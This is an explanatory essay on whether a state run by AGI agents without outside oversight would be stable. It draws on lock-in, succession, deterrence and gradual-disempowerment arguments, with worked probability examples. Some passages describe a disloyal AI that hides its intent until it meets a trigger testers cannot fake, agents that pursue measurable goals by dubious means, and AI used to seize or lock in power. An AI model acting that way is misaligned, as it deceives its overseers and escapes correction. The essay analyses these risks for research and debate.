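# Would an unregulated state run by AGI be stable? The arguments and the cases

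## What an AGI-controlled state would be and what would make it stable

An AGI-controlled state is a hypothetical country in which AI systems make and carry out most decisions of administration, policing, defence and economic policy. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, at least as well as they do it. No such country exists, but one could emerge gradually, without a coup. For example, a transport ministry might give its licensing work to AI agents, which clear the backlog in a week. A year later it gives them road planning and the budget. Other ministries follow, then the tax office, the police and the central bank, until most officials have little left to decide. The question is whether such a state would be stable if the courts and the parliament had also lost the power to overrule the agents, or had come to rely on the same ones.

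An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools as well as answering questions. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) compares a language model to a copilot that produces text on request, and an agent to an autopilot that makes a plan and carries it out using search engines, spreadsheets or other software. An institution is a lasting body with its own offices, rules and powers, such as a ministry or a court, that continues when the people in it change. "Unregulated" here means that no court, legislature, auditor or other body can inspect, overrule or switch off the AI systems. An unregulated state in this sense could still impose more rules on its citizens than any country does now.

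### From advice to decisions nobody reviews

Delegation means giving an AI system a task or decision that an official or manager used to handle, and it comes in degrees. Suppose a health ministry wants to buy 300 ambulances and has received five bids.

At the lowest step, the AI system only advises. It ranks the bids by price and delivery record, and an official reads the bids, follows or ignores the ranking, and answers for the choice. One step up, the system drafts the technical specification, the scoring scheme and the award letter, and the official corrects and signs them. This already shifts some power to the system, because whoever writes the specification can shut out a bidder by fixing the width of the vehicle, and an official who sees only the finished document may never notice.

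At the next step, the agent picks the winner, and an official has, say, ten days to stop the award. This is human review, in which a person checks the decision before or after it takes effect. At the top of the scale, the agent picks the winner, signs the contract, pays the invoices and answers the losing firms' complaints, and no official checks any of it.

The last two steps are less distinct than they appear on paper. If one official has to review 400 awards in a 40-hour week, each award gets six minutes, and nobody can read five ambulance bids in six minutes. The awards would still count as reviewed under the ministry's rulebook, but in practice the official would be approving whatever arrives.

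A ministry that delegates all its work to an AI agent is still regulated, because a losing bidder can sue and a state auditor can inspect its records. That protection ends when court rulings no longer bind the agent, or when the judge is another copy of it.

Governments have started to move up this scale. The OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government (2026) reports in *Governing with agentic AI* that nearly all governments in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, have adopted AI in some form. The group, whose members come from governments, sees a shift from tools that support decisions to systems that act. A person sets the goal and the boundaries and leaves the individual steps to the machine. The members also think these systems' abilities are growing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

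### Three senses of stability

People who argue about whether such a state would be stable often mean different things by "stable". Some mean persistence, where the same regime stays in power with the same aims. Others mean robustness, where institutions keep working through errors, attacks and shocks. Still others mean responsiveness, where the state continues to serve its people and they can correct it.

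A state can have one of these without the others. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 and kept power through the famine of the 1990s, when the public food system broke down and at least hundreds of thousands of people died. North Korea has shown great persistence, little robustness and almost no responsiveness. A democracy in which two parties alternate in office is nearly the opposite. Voters change its aims every few years, while its hospitals and courts keep running.

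A state run by AI agents could be persistent and robust without being at all responsive. The agents might keep the power on, pay every pension on time, repel every cyberattack, and hold for sixty years to aims that the founders wrote down in the first year and that most citizens have come to hate. The state's robustness would make matters worse for its citizens. Bad regimes have often fallen because they could no longer pay soldiers or feed cities, and a bad regime that never fails at these things gives its citizens no such opportunity to replace it. A stable state is therefore not necessarily a good one, and evidence that AI agents run things smoothly would settle only part of the question.

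### The trouble with checking a delegate

Whether an AGI-controlled state would be robust or responsive depends heavily on what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal delegates work to an agent, such as a lawyer, a company director, a civil servant, or now a piece of software, and the agent usually has better information than the principal. Kolt explains that before the work begins, an employer cannot be sure how competent a candidate is, and afterwards the employer often cannot tell whether the candidate did the job well. Economists count the time and money spent on checking, together with the harm that follows when the agent's conduct departs from the principal's goals, as "agency costs".

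These costs rise as the work becomes more complex and the agent's discretion grows, and they are highest when the principal could not have done the work. Checking everything the agent does doesn't avoid them, because a minister who rereads all five ambulance bids to make sure the agent chose well has saved no work by delegating.

Kolt also expects highly capable AI agents to reach measurable goals at the expense of goals that are hard to measure, and gives the example of an agent that runs an online business at a profit by dubious means. Similarly, a government agent told to cut the price per ambulance may buy vehicles that break down in their third winter. The accounts for the year of purchase would show the saving but not the harm to patients who later waited for an ambulance.

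States have managed human agents for centuries with salaries, promotion, inspection and the threat of dismissal or prison. Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work as well on agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale no human staff could match. On speed, Kolt quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 about using a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it". Wiener reasoned that if the action is over before anyone has the facts, the purpose built into the machine must be the right one.

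Copying matters at least as much as speed because copies of a model share its mistakes. Suppose a benefits office has 1,000 human caseworkers, each with a 2 per cent chance of misreading a new rule. If their mistakes are independent, about 20 of them will misread it. A claimant who meets one of the 20 can ask for a second opinion, and the chance that two caseworkers in a row misread the rule is 0.02 × 0.02, or one in 2,500. Now suppose the office replaces its staff with 1,000 copies of one AI model that has the same 2 per cent chance of misreading the rule. The expected number of caseworkers who misread it is still 20, but there is a 98 per cent chance that none do and a 2 per cent chance that all do. If all do, every appeal goes to a copy with the same misunderstanding.

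The example overstates both how independent human caseworkers' errors are and how uniformly copies of a model behave. Caseworkers share training and circulars, and copies can answer differently when the files in front of them differ. The example is still right that copies are more prone to correlated failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a model, a supplier or a flaw. A state that runs on copies of a few models is exposed to this in a way that a state run by officials who often disagree is not. Failures can also spread between systems that are not copies. Kolt points out that when agents rely on one another to coordinate, a fault in one could spread quickly to the rest.

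Software that is easy to copy is also easy to repair. An engineer can correct the misreading at all 1,000 desks by the evening, whereas retraining 20 stubborn caseworkers could take months. Software can also keep a full record of what it did, and it has no relatives to favor. An office of AI agents might therefore sometimes be more robust than the one it replaced. But someone has to notice the fault and have the authority to order the correction. An unregulated state by definition has no outside body that can do this, so it would have to rely on its own systems to find their own mistakes.

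In a state, it is also harder to say who the principal is. Voters delegate to a parliament, the parliament to ministers, ministers to officials, and officials to AI agents that may pass parts of the job to further agents. Any of these parties, or the company that trained the model, might turn the system to its own ends. Political scientists call it capture when a private or criminal interest gains control of a public institution or of those who build its systems. A briber has to win over many people to capture an office of 1,000 officials, but may need only one compromised engineer to capture an office of 1,000 copies of the same AI.

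### The governing machine of 1948

The worry about who would control a governing machine is almost as old as the electronic computer. On 28 December 1948, *Le Monde* published an article by the Dominican friar and philosopher Dominique Dubarle on the possibility of a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing. He was reviewing *Cybernetics*, Wiener's book on control and communication in animals and machines, published only weeks before. Triclot's *La machine à gouverner* (2010) describes the review as the first account of cybernetics. Dubarle imagined a machine that would gather information on production and markets, predict how the public would react, and work out the best decision for the state. It would make the state the best-informed player in every game, able to offer all the others a choice between ruin and cooperation. One of the article's headlines promised the "statistical happiness"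 of the masses, with a question mark in brackets after "happiness" (reprinted in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal*, 2021).

Dubarle also asked about stability. He argued that human affairs are games whose rules change while people play them, partly because the players react to each result. Predictions therefore become outdated, and he thought the Gallup poll had just got the American election of 1948 wrong for this reason. He thought the system could be stable only if the mass of players stayed unaware enough for skilled players to exploit them, or if people had enough goodwill to leave the decisions to a privileged few. In either case the system would last because the public had stopped directing it, and Dubarle feared that the outcome would be "a world worse than hell for every clear mind".

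Wiener quoted the article at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, later revised), but he thought the governing machine far too crude to take control of humanity on its own. He feared instead that a person or group might use such machines to increase their control over everyone else, or that political leaders might govern by techniques as narrow and indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them. He extended the point to bureaus, armies and corporations, which he called machines of flesh and blood. His reassurance depended on the machines of his day being unable to handle the many ways human situations can turn out, so it weakens as machines improve, while his warning applies however capable they are.

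### What AI agents can do in late 2026

AI models have improved a great deal. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, rates tasks by how long a skilled person needs for them. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task that the leading models could complete doubled every four months on METR's original chart, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. The doubling time is more certain than the task lengths themselves. When the blogger ErnestScribbler reworked METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the doubling time changed by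 less than 10 per cent, while the task lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Everyday work is harder for these systems than tests with checkable answers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI's agents finished 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October, twice the share in March, but the rate ranged from 79 per cent for one kind of task to 25 per cent for another. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Judgment remains a weak spot, and Newsroom America reports that models are still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So AGI as defined above does not exist yet. Today's agents could compare the five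 ambulance bids quite well, but much of government consists of questions that call for judgment, such as whether the country needs ambulances more than clinics.

One view is that if the agents do become good enough and a state hands itself over to them, AGI could keep the regime and its aims in place indefinitely, which is called lock-in. Another view, called gradual disempowerment, is that the state would slowly stop answering to its people because it no longer needed their work or consent. "AI as Normal Technology" argues that competition and oversight would limit what anyone delegates, so an unregulated AGI-controlled state would not arise.

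## The argument that AGI could make a state last indefinitely

Every government so far has depended on people who grow old, change their minds and sometimes rebel. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI could end this dependence. The paper claims that a regime with AGI could preserve a detailed account of its aims without loss, and could build institutions out of AI systems that pursue those aims competently until something outside stops them. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution together and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years and perhaps trillions.

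The argument also requires AGI that works at least as cheaply as people do, though it doesn't have to be cleverer than them. An everlasting regime might not be possible on the day AGI arrives, since somebody would first have to spend time and money on making the systems stable. The argument mainly addresses whether such a regime is feasible, and only briefly how likely one is.

### Why regimes have fallen so far

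The obvious evidence against the claim is that no regime has lasted anything close to a million years. Finnveden and colleagues respond by examining what brought down past regimes and asking whether each cause would still apply.

Foreign enemies brought down some regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended in military defeat after twelve years, and the Aztec empire fell to Spanish invaders and their local allies after about a century. A world government, or something close to it, would remove this threat by leaving nobody outside to invade. But establishing one would take a political change that AGI alone doesn't bring about. An AGI-controlled state with 190 neighbours would still have to win its wars or deter them.

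AI systems also do not age or die as human rulers do. A regime that kept copies of them in many places would not lose them to an accident or an assassin.

New technology has changed what people value and who holds power. Farming brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. Such upheavals would stop once there were no major technologies left to invent. The authors think they could stop much sooner if one coalition were already dominant and had as many loyal AI agents as it wanted, since no invention would then let a weak faction overtake it. They concede in a footnote that a regime might want to stay in power, obey its population and leave people's beliefs alone, and that it could not do all three if an invention led people to want a different regime.

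The last cause is rebellion. A regime can fall because its soldiers and police turn on it or stand aside, or because rebels defeat the forces that stay loyal. In Romania in December 1989, the army changed sides and Ceaușescu's government fell within days. An army of AI systems that shared the regime's aims would not change sides, and with enough of them the regime could defeat any rebels. But the machines would also obey anyone else who gained control of them, including the organisers of an AI-enabled coup.

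### Succession as the weak point

The economist Bryan Caplan had made a narrower argument in "The totalitarian threat", his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He thought totalitarian rule was most vulnerable at succession. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and neither faced a serious internal threat. But after Stalin's death, Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers and let some anti-Stalinists publish, and after Mao's, Deng Xiaoping in effect returned Chinese farming to private hands. The Soviet leadership later reversed part of Khrushchev's thaw, but by 1985 it was running out of reliable veterans of the Stalin years and appointed Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54. The Soviet Union was dissolved six years later.

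Caplan argues that poor performance does not explain why these systems failed, because communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. In his view, the new leaders were unwilling to go on sacrificing lives and wealth.

Caplan traces totalitarian leaders' loss of faith mainly to the outside world. Senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can cut off contact, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it stops learning from others and eventually falls so far behind that a neighbour can overthrow it at little risk. So a totalitarian state with free neighbours must either expose its future leaders to them or decline. A state without free neighbours avoids this dilemma, which is why Caplan feared world government. He also feared any technology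 that helps with succession. Better surveillance of ordinary citizens worried him less, because the main threat to such a regime is secret doubters inside the party. In 2008 he was thinking of brain scans that expose the doubters and medicine that keeps the dictator alive. AGI would solve the succession problem more directly, because a copy of the system that ruled last year could rule next year.

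Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. This is in tension with Caplan's account of how a ruler's death affects a regime, though that account rests on very few cases (he counts the whole collapse of the Soviet bloc as roughly one observation). The two are partly compatible, because Sandberg's figure is about how long a ruler holds office, while Caplan asks whether the ruler's aims survive him. But the figure does suggest that most dictators lose power for reasons other than ageing. A ruler who never aged but still relied on human guards would therefore gain little, so the case for lock-in needs AI systems in the army and the ministries as well as at the top.

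### How a regime's aims would survive

The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god but one and gave his monuments names meaning that they would last forever. After his death, the Egyptians gradually went back to their old gods and demolished many of the monuments. Even when a founder's writings survive, they record little of what the founder thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma created by a new technology.

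Finnveden and colleagues propose storing a mind instead of a text. The mind could be a whole-brain emulation (a working digital copy of a person's brain), if anyone learns to make one. Otherwise, it could be an AGI that has spent a long time asking the founders how their principles apply to thousands of unusual cases. If the founders had written "keep the country democratic", the AGI could later judge whether a proposed change to the voting age fit what they meant.

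Keeping the data intact is the easy part. If a computer stores each item several times, the chance that random damage changes most of the copies falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. Running each step of a calculation on several machines and passing on the most common answer protects calculations in the same way. A computation of *w* steps then takes roughly *w* × log *w* steps, which is practical even when *w* is enormous. Keeping copies in many cities protects the system against fires and earthquakes.

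Faithful execution is harder because it requires alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intended. The paper acknowledges that nobody has solved this problem, but argues that a dominant regime would face an easier version of it. The regime could make do with AI of human ability, which is easier to check than AI far cleverer than its inspectors. It could ban competing systems, which would let it use slow and wasteful methods. Slightly misaligned systems would also be good enough if they followed the founders' wishes more closely than a long line of human heirs would.

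The health ministry's purchasing agent from the previous section has spent ten years learning about ambulance makers, and it may have picked up a habit its designers never wanted, such as avoiding any supplier that complains. To guard against this, the regime could reset the agent every month to a thoroughly tested version. Where the job needs a long memory, the regime could require a second copy that has read much less to approve each large contract. For a question without precedent, it could start up the original stored mind, which has not drifted, and brief it from scratch.

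The remaining threats come from outside the institution. Natural disasters that endanger a whole civilisation are rare, and most do so by filling the air with dust that blocks the sun for a few years. AI systems don't eat, so they would need only an energy source that doesn't depend on sunlight. Against human opponents, the paper suggests that a dominant institution might need only enough surveillance to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving to settle other parts of space. The main exception it gives is an encounter with an alien civilisation, which is probably billions of years away.

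### Five copies and a shared flaw

Several of these safeguards rely on consulting more than one copy of the AI. One proposal is to have a large number of AI systems with slightly different backgrounds judge a question separately and take a majority vote, which would remove any drift that is effectively random.

Voting among copies makes errors much rarer if the errors are random. Suppose five copies vote on whether an order is compatible with the founders' aims, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only if at least three copies are wrong. There are ten ways to choose three copies out of five, so the chance that exactly three are wrong is 10 × 0.01³ × 0.99², or about 0.0000098. The chance that four or five are wrong adds almost nothing. The majority is therefore wrong about once in 100,000 decisions, a thousand times less often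 than a single copy.

Now add a flaw that all the copies share, perhaps a gap in their training, which makes every one of them give the same wrong answer in 0.1 per cent of decisions. The chance of a wrong majority rises to about 0.00101, or once in 990 decisions. A flaw ten times rarer than the individual errors has made the panel about a hundred times less reliable, and a bigger panel doesn't help:

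| Copies voting | Wrong majority, independent errors only | Wrong majority, with the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 990 |
| 11 | 1 in 2.3 billion | 1 in 1,000 |

A regime that used five copies to make a million such decisions a year would expect about ten wrong ones if the copies' errors were independent, and about a thousand if the copies had the shared flaw. Most of those errors might be harmless. But if the flaw affects what the copies are loyal to, one wrong decision could end the regime or turn it into something its founders would have hated.

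A panel whose members fail for different reasons would help. If three separately built models each had such a flaw, and the flaws were unrelated, two of the three would fail together on only about one decision in 330,000. But models that learn from similar data by similar methods may well have similar gaps, and a regime that wants every system to share one set of aims has a reason to build them alike.

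Finnveden and colleagues accept that redundancy protects only against uncorrelated errors. They think independence is a fair assumption for small hardware faults but not for larger disturbances. To guard against flaws in the systems' aims, they rely instead on tests in simulated crises and inspection of the systems' internal computations. The whole argument therefore depends on alignment and on checks that don't share the fault they are meant to detect. They call their argument solid on storing aims and fending off disruption, but less certain on carrying out those aims, because they cannot rule out every possible source of drift.

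### Drift, bad aims and surprises

Testing may not expose an AI system that behaves well until it meets a signal nobody can fake. Multiplying two very large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product may be beyond any tester. A disloyal system could wait to act until it sees the two factors of some well-known product, which it could check instantly. No test would set it off, because the testers cannot produce the factors. Finnveden and colleagues would have other systems supervise it whenever such an input turned up, and would have inspectors look inside it beforehand for the intention to act this way. Whether inspectors could find that intention is uncertain. By 2022 a team at OpenAI had, after a lot of work, understood one small part of a neural network in great detail. Finnveden and colleagues expect that many copies of an AGI could do the same for the rest, and think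 it more likely than not that an institution willing to spend heavily could eventually build highly transparent AGI.

When the world has changed a great deal in unexpected ways, it is hard to tell whether a system has drifted from its original aims or sensibly applied them to new facts. The paper suggests briefing many copies of the original mind, each with the evidence in a different order, and letting them debate the question. If the verdict depends on the order, something is wrong. The regime can then choose a safe second-best option and keep its systems away from whatever argument caused the trouble. It could go further and forbid philosophy, or halt technological progress so that no new kind of situation arises.

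Banning invention would probably work, but it would do terrible harm. It is also an option only for a regime without competitors, since a state that bans invention while its neighbours keep inventing is in the same position as Caplan's hermit kingdoms.

The objection that the founders may have specified their aims badly is harder to answer. One reply is that an approximate match can be enough, which is convincing for some aims. A system that exists to prevent the use of weapons of mass destruction doesn't have to settle every borderline case as its makers would have. But all the checks described so far compare a system's conduct with the stored aim, or with what the stored mind would have said, so none of them can show that the aim was a mistake. If the founders told the health ministry to minimise the price per ambulance, five loyal copies would vote for the cheapest ambulances even if those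 broke down in their third winter, and the supervisor would find nothing wrong with the vote.

### Rivals who attack first

The argument so far assumes that the regime has no serious rival. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that if a state made an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI, rivals would sabotage its projects before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and hope that the threat would make states hold back. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the idea against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They restate the original paper's premise that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an advantage nobody could overcome.

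Deterring AI projects is only loosely comparable to nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while AI deterrence threatens preventive action, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* explains. Everyone would notice a nuclear strike, but a rival trying to stop an AI project in time has to judge from outside how much progress a closed data centre has made, and may strike too late or at the wrong target. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that deterrence would slow AI development but not stop it permanently. If the leading projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which the paper considers dangerously unstable.

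Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubts that a lead in AI would bring total dominance. A country that was behind could steal the leader's models, and it could probably harden its nuclear forces enough to keep the ability to strike back. An AGI-controlled state could not rule the world if its rivals kept their missiles, but having missiles of its own would make it unsafe to invade. It might then last a long time as one country among many, provided it kept up with the others. To keep up, it would have to go on learning and changing, which would risk drift.

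Finnveden and colleagues do not directly answer the deterrence argument, because they assume dominance and ask what would follow. They say they chose this assumption to show that stability is feasible in at least one set of circumstances, and that the assumption may turn out to be unnecessary.

### From the first AGI project to a world government

*AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note from the research organisation Forethought, describes how one AGI project might become dominant without any agreement among the great powers. Whoever builds the first AGI must decide whom it obeys, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If the AGI then speeds up AI research so much that far more capable systems soon follow, the project could automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army and disarm other powers without bloodshed. That would make the board a world government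 in practice, whether or not anyone had planned it. The note calls this scenario speculative and says it depends on how fast the progress is, how long it lasts and how far one project can manage it alone.

Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to end up in this position, because its home government could notice and take it over. No higher authority could take over a government project, though other countries could threaten war or withhold parts of the chip supply chain until they got access to the model. The prospect of a world government also gives outsiders a reason to steal the model, cut corners on safety or attack. The note therefore favours a temporary coalition of democracies that gives the countries left out large benefits and credible guarantees of their sovereignty.

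Part of the case for a coalition is a calculation much like the one for the five-copy vote. If each democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy, and four would have to agree, the chance falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. This again assumes that the chances are independent, but leaders who answer to similar voters in the same crisis and take advice from the same AI might well all want autocracy at the same time.

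Caplan had rejected the underlying scenario in 2008, because he thought modern communications made it highly implausible that the first country to achieve such a breakthrough could keep it to itself long enough to reorder world politics. He estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand, though he admitted that this involved guesswork. He put the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25 per cent if it fell to one. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives a figure below 1 per cent, from what it calls a highly simplified calculation. None of these numbers deserves much weight in itself, but the 250-fold gap between Caplan's two conditional estimates shows how much he thought depended on the survival of independent rivals.

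### Persistence and its price

The case that a regime could persist is strong if it has solved alignment and has no rivals. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that such a regime could last a few million years on Earth, because it could do so while standing completely still. At first it would only need enough stability to last a few decades, and it could use that time to extend its stability to a few centuries. The case is much weaker for one country among many, although even a dictatorship that lasted 200 years would be bad for the people living in it.

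The state's robustness is less clear. Spare copies would protect it against earthquakes and broken hardware, but a flaw shared by every copy could still stop all the ministries at once. The state might also miss warnings of disaster. Caplan observed that totalitarian regimes are poor at foreseeing disasters because people are afraid to report them, and cited Stalin, who ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. AI systems need not fear arrest, but a regime might reset any copy whose conclusions look disloyal. If a copy finds that the founders' farming policy will cause a famine, it may look disloyal, and the reset would erase its finding. Stricter protection against drift would make such losses more common.

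A state preserved by these methods could still be responsive, since they could protect a good constitution as well as a bad one. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution might be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. The agents would defend elections as stubbornly as another regime's agents defend its dictator. The founders would have to want this and specify it correctly from the start. In an unregulated state, no court could step in if the agents later misread a result. Citizens would have to rely on whatever leverage they still had over a state that no longer needed them as soldiers, clerks or taxpayers.

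## The argument that a state run by AI would stop answering to its people

Whether an AGI-controlled state would answer to its people depends on why governments listen to people now. Two works from early 2025 argue that governments listen because rulers have always needed other people to pay taxes, work, fight and obey, and that AI could end this need. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a state that gradually stops answering to its citizens over years, without anyone planning it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a president, general or company director who uses AI to seize power, possibly within a day.

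### What rulers have needed from their people

Kulveit and colleagues think that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well because none of them could work without people. Their account of the state draws on Charles Tilly, the historical sociologist who traced how European states grew out of a thousand years of war. Wars were expensive. A king could send soldiers to take grain and silver by force, but the soldiers cost money too, and villagers hid what they had. It was often cheaper to bargain, so kings gave landowners and merchants assemblies, courts and some say over spending in return for taxes.

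Charles I of England ruled without a parliament for eleven years, then called one in 1640, when he needed money for a war against the Scots. The parliament that met that autumn soon outlawed a tax he had been levying without parliamentary consent. As armies grew, ordinary people had more to bargain with. Britain conscripted millions of men in the First World War, and in 1918 it gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many women over 30.

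Historians disagree about how much citizens' leverage explains the rise of democracy. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* concedes that no single theory of democracy's causes is generally accepted, but argues that industrial society gave citizens many ways to put pressure on rulers by refusing to cooperate. Some rulers also gave up power because they came to believe they should. Reading Voltaire, for example, persuaded a few French aristocrats. If such convictions were a major cause of democracy, rights might survive after citizens lose their leverage.

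Economists have formalized the bargaining story. In *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), which builds on work by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, an elite chooses how much income to redistribute, and the mass of people choose whether to accept it or revolt. The elite redistributes just enough to make revolt not worthwhile, so revolutions never happen in the model, but the threat of one still determines how much the elite redistributes.

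A simplified version with invented numbers shows what AI could change. Let *p* be the chance that a revolt succeeds, *V* what people would gain by winning, and *c* what they would lose by revolting, whether they win or not. To prevent a revolt, the elite has to hand over at least *pV* − *c*. If national income is 100, *V* is 60, *c* is 10 and *p* is 0.4, the elite must give up 24 − 10 = 14. Now suppose AI-run police and drones cut *p* to 0.1. Then *pV* − *c* is 6 − 10 = −4, so the elite can keep everything.

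Threats of revolt come and go, so people can't rely on a promise made under threat once the danger has passed. *Crisis without Collapse* explains the vote and constitutional social rights as ways to make such promises binding. It cites Aidt and Jensen, who found that extensions of the vote across Europe between 1820 and 1938 followed signs that revolution was becoming more likely. In the 1880s, Bismarck secured peace with social insurance while banning the socialist party whose supporters he was trying to win over.

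The model leaves open whether a vote won under threat would last if the threat disappeared for good. Rich democracies have kept the vote through decades in which nobody seriously expected a revolution, which is encouraging. But they needed their citizens' taxes and labour during that time, so their record can't show how the vote would fare if they needed neither.

### A state that taxes machines

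Kulveit and colleagues think AI could replace citizens in all the roles that gave them influence. If AI does most of the paid work, the state will get its revenue by taxing AI firms instead of wages. If AI does most of the office work, ministers will still sign the laws, but they will ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing ones mean. Officials who insist on deciding for themselves may look slow, or like a security risk. And if AI does most of the policing and fighting, a government facing a crowd will no longer have to worry that its forces might disobey.

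The change in revenue is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose a state collects 100 billion crowns a year, with 80 billion from taxes on wages, 5 billion from AI firms and 15 billion from everything else. Twenty years later, AI firms provide 80 billion and wage taxes 5 billion. Citizens who are angry with the government can still refuse to pay their wage taxes or stop working, but the ​wage taxes they can withhold are now only 5% of its revenue.

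| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | 80 billion | 5 billion |
| Taxes on AI firms | 5 billion | 80 billion |
| Other taxes | 15 billion | 15 billion |
| Lost if half of all wage tax goes unpaid for a year | 40 billion | 2.5 billion |
| Wage tax lost if 60 per cent of workers strike for a month | 4 billion | 0.25 billion |

In the first period, a tax revolt on this scale cuts the budget by 40 per cent, and the government has to negotiate or stop paying its own police. In the second, it cuts the budget by 2.5 per cent, which the treasury could borrow within a week. A general strike also loses more force than the table shows. In the first period it stops trains, hospitals and power stations as well as tax payments, while in the second AI systems keep most of these running.

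The government would also have less financial reason to look after its people. Suppose that schooling a child costs 100,000 crowns and adds 250,000 to the wage tax that child will pay over a lifetime. Even a government that cares only about money will pay for it. If the tax gain shrinks in the same proportion as wage taxes in the table, it falls to about 16,000 crowns, and only a government that cares about children, or still fears their parents, will pay for the schooling.

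The owners of a few AI firms would still have leverage over this state. If one firm paid 30 billion of the 80 billion, its threat to move abroad would alarm the treasury far more than any tax revolt. The state would respond to these owners, so they would have captured it without bribing anyone.

### Oil money as a test

Some states already live on income that their people do little to produce. Under the resource curse, a country rich in oil or minerals ends up with less democracy, fewer civil liberties and slower development than its wealth would suggest. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes an "intelligence curse", proposed by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in which automation would affect advanced economies as oil has affected others.

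Kulveit and colleagues use the comparison too, and so does *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing the use of AI before governments lose their reasons to care about citizens. *Position* names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states that earn most of their income from oil, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where average incomes are well above the world average. Saudi citizens have money but little political power, and a state funded by AI taxes might treat its people the same way, paying everyone a generous allowance without letting them vote on it.

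Norway is the usual counterexample. It has a lot of oil and is among the most democratic countries in the world. But it already had strong institutions when it found the oil in 1969, more than half a century after all adult Norwegians had won the vote. The government also puts its oil income into a fund and spends only a small part of it each year. Norwegians still pay heavy taxes on their wages, staff the ministries and serve as conscripts. Norway therefore shows that a windfall need not ruin a democracy that still depends on its people in other ways, but we can't infer from it what would happen if the state no longer needed clerks and soldiers either.

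The Gulf states are a closer test of that. In 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, the Saudi king announced about 130 billion dollars of new spending on housing, jobs and benefits. His government hardly needed its citizens' taxes, so it most likely spent the money because it feared them, much as the model of redistribution and revolt predicts. Bahrain had recruited many of its police abroad. Foreign police with no relatives among the people they police are the closest precedent so far for AI police. Bahrain put down mass protests that year with help from Saudi troops, and its king made few lasting concessions.

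Two countries are weak evidence, and oil states differ in religion, history and foreign protection as well as in who guards their rulers. Still, they suggest that replacing soldiers and police with AI would make a government less responsive than replacing taxpayers would. A government that no longer needs its citizens' money may still spend money to keep their goodwill, as long as it isn't sure it could put down an uprising.

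### How the economy, culture and the state weaken one another's checks

People who lose influence in one part of society can usually turn to another. Workers who are easy to replace may vote for a party that protects them, and voters the government ignores may strike or shame it in the newspapers. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI would weaken all these defences at the same time.

Suppose a haulage company replaces its 20,000 lorry drivers with AI. The drivers' union loses its members and their dues, while the company's profits double. The drivers ask parliament to require a person in every cab. The company can now spend far more than the union on lobbying, and it tells ministers that neighbouring countries have no such rule. It also pays for thousands of AI-written articles and videos portraying human drivers as a danger to children. After a few years, most voters agree. Parliament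 rejects the proposal, other companies follow, and in the next dispute parliament hears from fewer workers and more AI firms. All this can happen without anyone wanting to abolish democracy, and with AI systems that do only what their owners ask.

Culture shapes what people want from the state. Kulveit and colleagues point out that ideas have so far needed living, working people to spread them. A belief that made its followers starve or stop working tended to die out with them. If AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, that limit disappears, and ideas that are bad for people could spread as easily as any others.

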